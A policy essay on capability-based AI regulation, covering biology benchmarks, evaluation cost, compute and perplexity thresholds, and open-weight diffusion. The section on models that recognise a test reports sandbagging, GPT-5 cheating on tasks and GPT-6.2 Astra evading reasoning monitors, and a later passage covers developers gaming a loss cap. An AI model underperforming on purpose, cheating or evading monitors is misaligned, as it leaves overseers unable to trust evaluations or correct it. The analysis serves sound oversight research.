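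A legislature could turn these results into very different rules. A law covering any model that beats the median expert on Screening Evasion would apply to every model that answered, including Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. A law that covered only models scoring at least 0.7 would apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Neither law would settle whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are covered, because they refused the task, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could do it. To find out, a regulator would need the developer to supply a version that doesn't refuse. Testing that version matters most if someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

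The human scores are a weak baseline. Only nine to thirteen experts completed each task, and their results varied widely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, not by writing a program, and some of the experts' mistakes were in the code. They also note that there is no agreed definition of an expert, which is also a problem for laws that refer to "expert-level assistance", as California's does.

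### From a test score to real harm

Liu and colleagues also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a real robot. A person sent the model photographs of the equipment and passed on any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. This is good evidence that the skill is real, but the experiments used a commercial kit, harmless DNA and a working laboratory.

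ABC-Bench covers only some of the steps between an idea and a dangerous piece of DNA, and an attacker would still have to turn that DNA into a weapon. Suppose a project has six steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing them all is about one in 15,600. If AI raises the chance to 90% for two of the steps and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises about twentyfold, to one in 770, but the attempt would still almost certainly fail.

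Laboratory tests can estimate the figures for the steps they cover. They can't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether those people would give up after the first failure, or whether a supplier or the police would notice them. Researchers can pay volunteers to imitate an attacker, but volunteers work safely, during office hours and without fear of arrest. The tests also don't measure benefits, and a vaccine developer may buy a model because of the same score that worries a biosecurity official.

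### Scores that hide unreliable work

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family, the average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between best-case and consistent performance was 80 percentage points.

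Small error rates compound over long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that completes each step correctly 97% of the time has a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake.

The score a regulator should use depends on who is misusing the model. A hacker can run an attack program, see that it fails and ask again, so the relevant score is the model's best result in many tries. A novice growing a virus may be unable to tell a good instruction from a bad one until weeks of work have failed, so the model's consistency matters much more. A single legal threshold for "dangerous capability" would probably be too strict for one of these cases or too lenient for the other.

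### Why measurement is getting harder

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

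Longer tasks make the tests more expensive, since testers have to pay people to do the same work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a set of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current pace, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed within about a month by one that completes half of those tasks. The next set, at 64 hours per task, would cost twice as much. A large government could pay for this, but the results might be out of date by the time a contractor had recruited the specialists.

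Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's less clear-cut tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Planning a biological experiment is closer to work where progress is uncertain, so a regulator who inferred biological danger from a programming score could overestimate it.

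Outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and could publish its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could say that it had seen the evidence and describe in general terms what was missing, but a court deciding whether a developer had broken a capability limit would need more.

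### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. It could deliberately do badly and appear less capable than it is, or avoid misconduct that it would commit elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. The system card doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra hid any dangerous ability.

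Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an assessment of GPT-5 in which an AI reviewer read that reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also showed that the model had cheated on many tasks. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also gave METR more confidence in the results.

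The check works only if the written reasoning is informative. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessors at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a clean result from the same method would be less reassuring now than it was for GPT-5. This is a more serious problem for a capability criterion than cost, because a regulator can buy more tests but can't do much with a low score without knowing whether the model performed as well as it could.

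### How well training compute tracks capability

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the EU, California and New York all use training compute as a first test, but compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic revealed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took much more compute.

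backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. One commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. If so, Anthropic has trained models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but many of its other models appear to fall below it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

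Better software explains much of this. Epoch AI finds that it lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, just above the EU's threshold, and would fall below it in 2027. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, since they let more companies reach the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold will cover more mediocre models and miss more of the dangerous ones.

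Developers have also found ways to improve a model after it has learned to predict text. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, and they let it reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Growth sped up at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. Compute thresholds can count the reinforcement learning, but *Beyond Training* found that they ignore the computing a model uses to answer.

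### Perplexity as a better proxy

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested replacing compute with something closer to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does so. The usual figure is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the *loss*:

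> log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of pieces of text in the test, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions produce a lower number. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures follow the formula above, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 40%, and the third model 47%. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, which would correspond to a probability of roughly 50%.

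*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Perplexity has advantages as a measure for setting such limits. A computer can calculate it, so nobody has to hire biologists, and the scale doesn't run out, as a test's does when models get every question right. Unlike compute, it also reflects better software. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

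But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the same blog post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone who used both models would have noticed an enormous difference.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in detail in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal reports the numbers Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

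| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

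These examples come mostly from the period when developers first applied large-scale reinforcement learning to models they already had. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a broader test, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It estimates how a model's score on Epoch AI's index depends on its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

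If the same relationship held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into every other kind of improvement. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile, but it would limit progress much less than the word "cap" suggests.

Developers might also be able to game the measure, a problem that Ivanov mentions but does not solve. Under a cap, a developer would want its model's loss to look worse than it is, which is usually easier than making it look better. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could otherwise be highly capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones would resemble Nvidia's decision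 to slow the A800's connections and leave its processor unchanged.

Even honest developers can't easily compare results, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Regulators could fix this by requiring all developers to measure loss on the same secret text and in the same unit. Ivanov found that the choice between web pages, code and other material made little difference to the main result, which suggests that a common test is feasible.

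Kaplan would combine three other measures: a general capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify these measures. They would cover more of what matters, but the problems of expensive tasks, redacted evidence and models that recognise tests would return. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so each would benefit from a limit that constrained the other more.

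Neither company's headline number is specific enough for the biological-weapons rule. Removing virology from the training data could make a model much less useful to an attacker while hardly changing its perplexity on computer code or its average score over dozens of benchmarks. Perplexity could reasonably help decide which models need testing, as compute does now, but it can't replace the tests.

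### How soon others catch up

A capability rule that covers only the leading companies works only until other developers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An average score may therefore not show how quickly a particular dangerous skill spreads.

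In ABC-Bench, the two open-weight models beat the experts' average on all three tasks. On Screening Evasion, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 and refused few requests. If a developer spends four months building better filters for a dangerous ability, people may therefore be able to download a comparable model with weaker filters before the developer has finished.

A delay of a few months can still help if governments use it, for instance to repair hospital software before attackers get the same tools as defenders. It helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown virus in that time.

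A capability threshold that covers every model within a year of the best would include one that is three months behind, whereas a list of today's leading companies would not. But bringing a model within the law's scope doesn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Liu and colleagues suggest withholding the most dangerous abilities from widely available models while giving accredited researchers access. A use ban would still apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home, but no company would see the requests.
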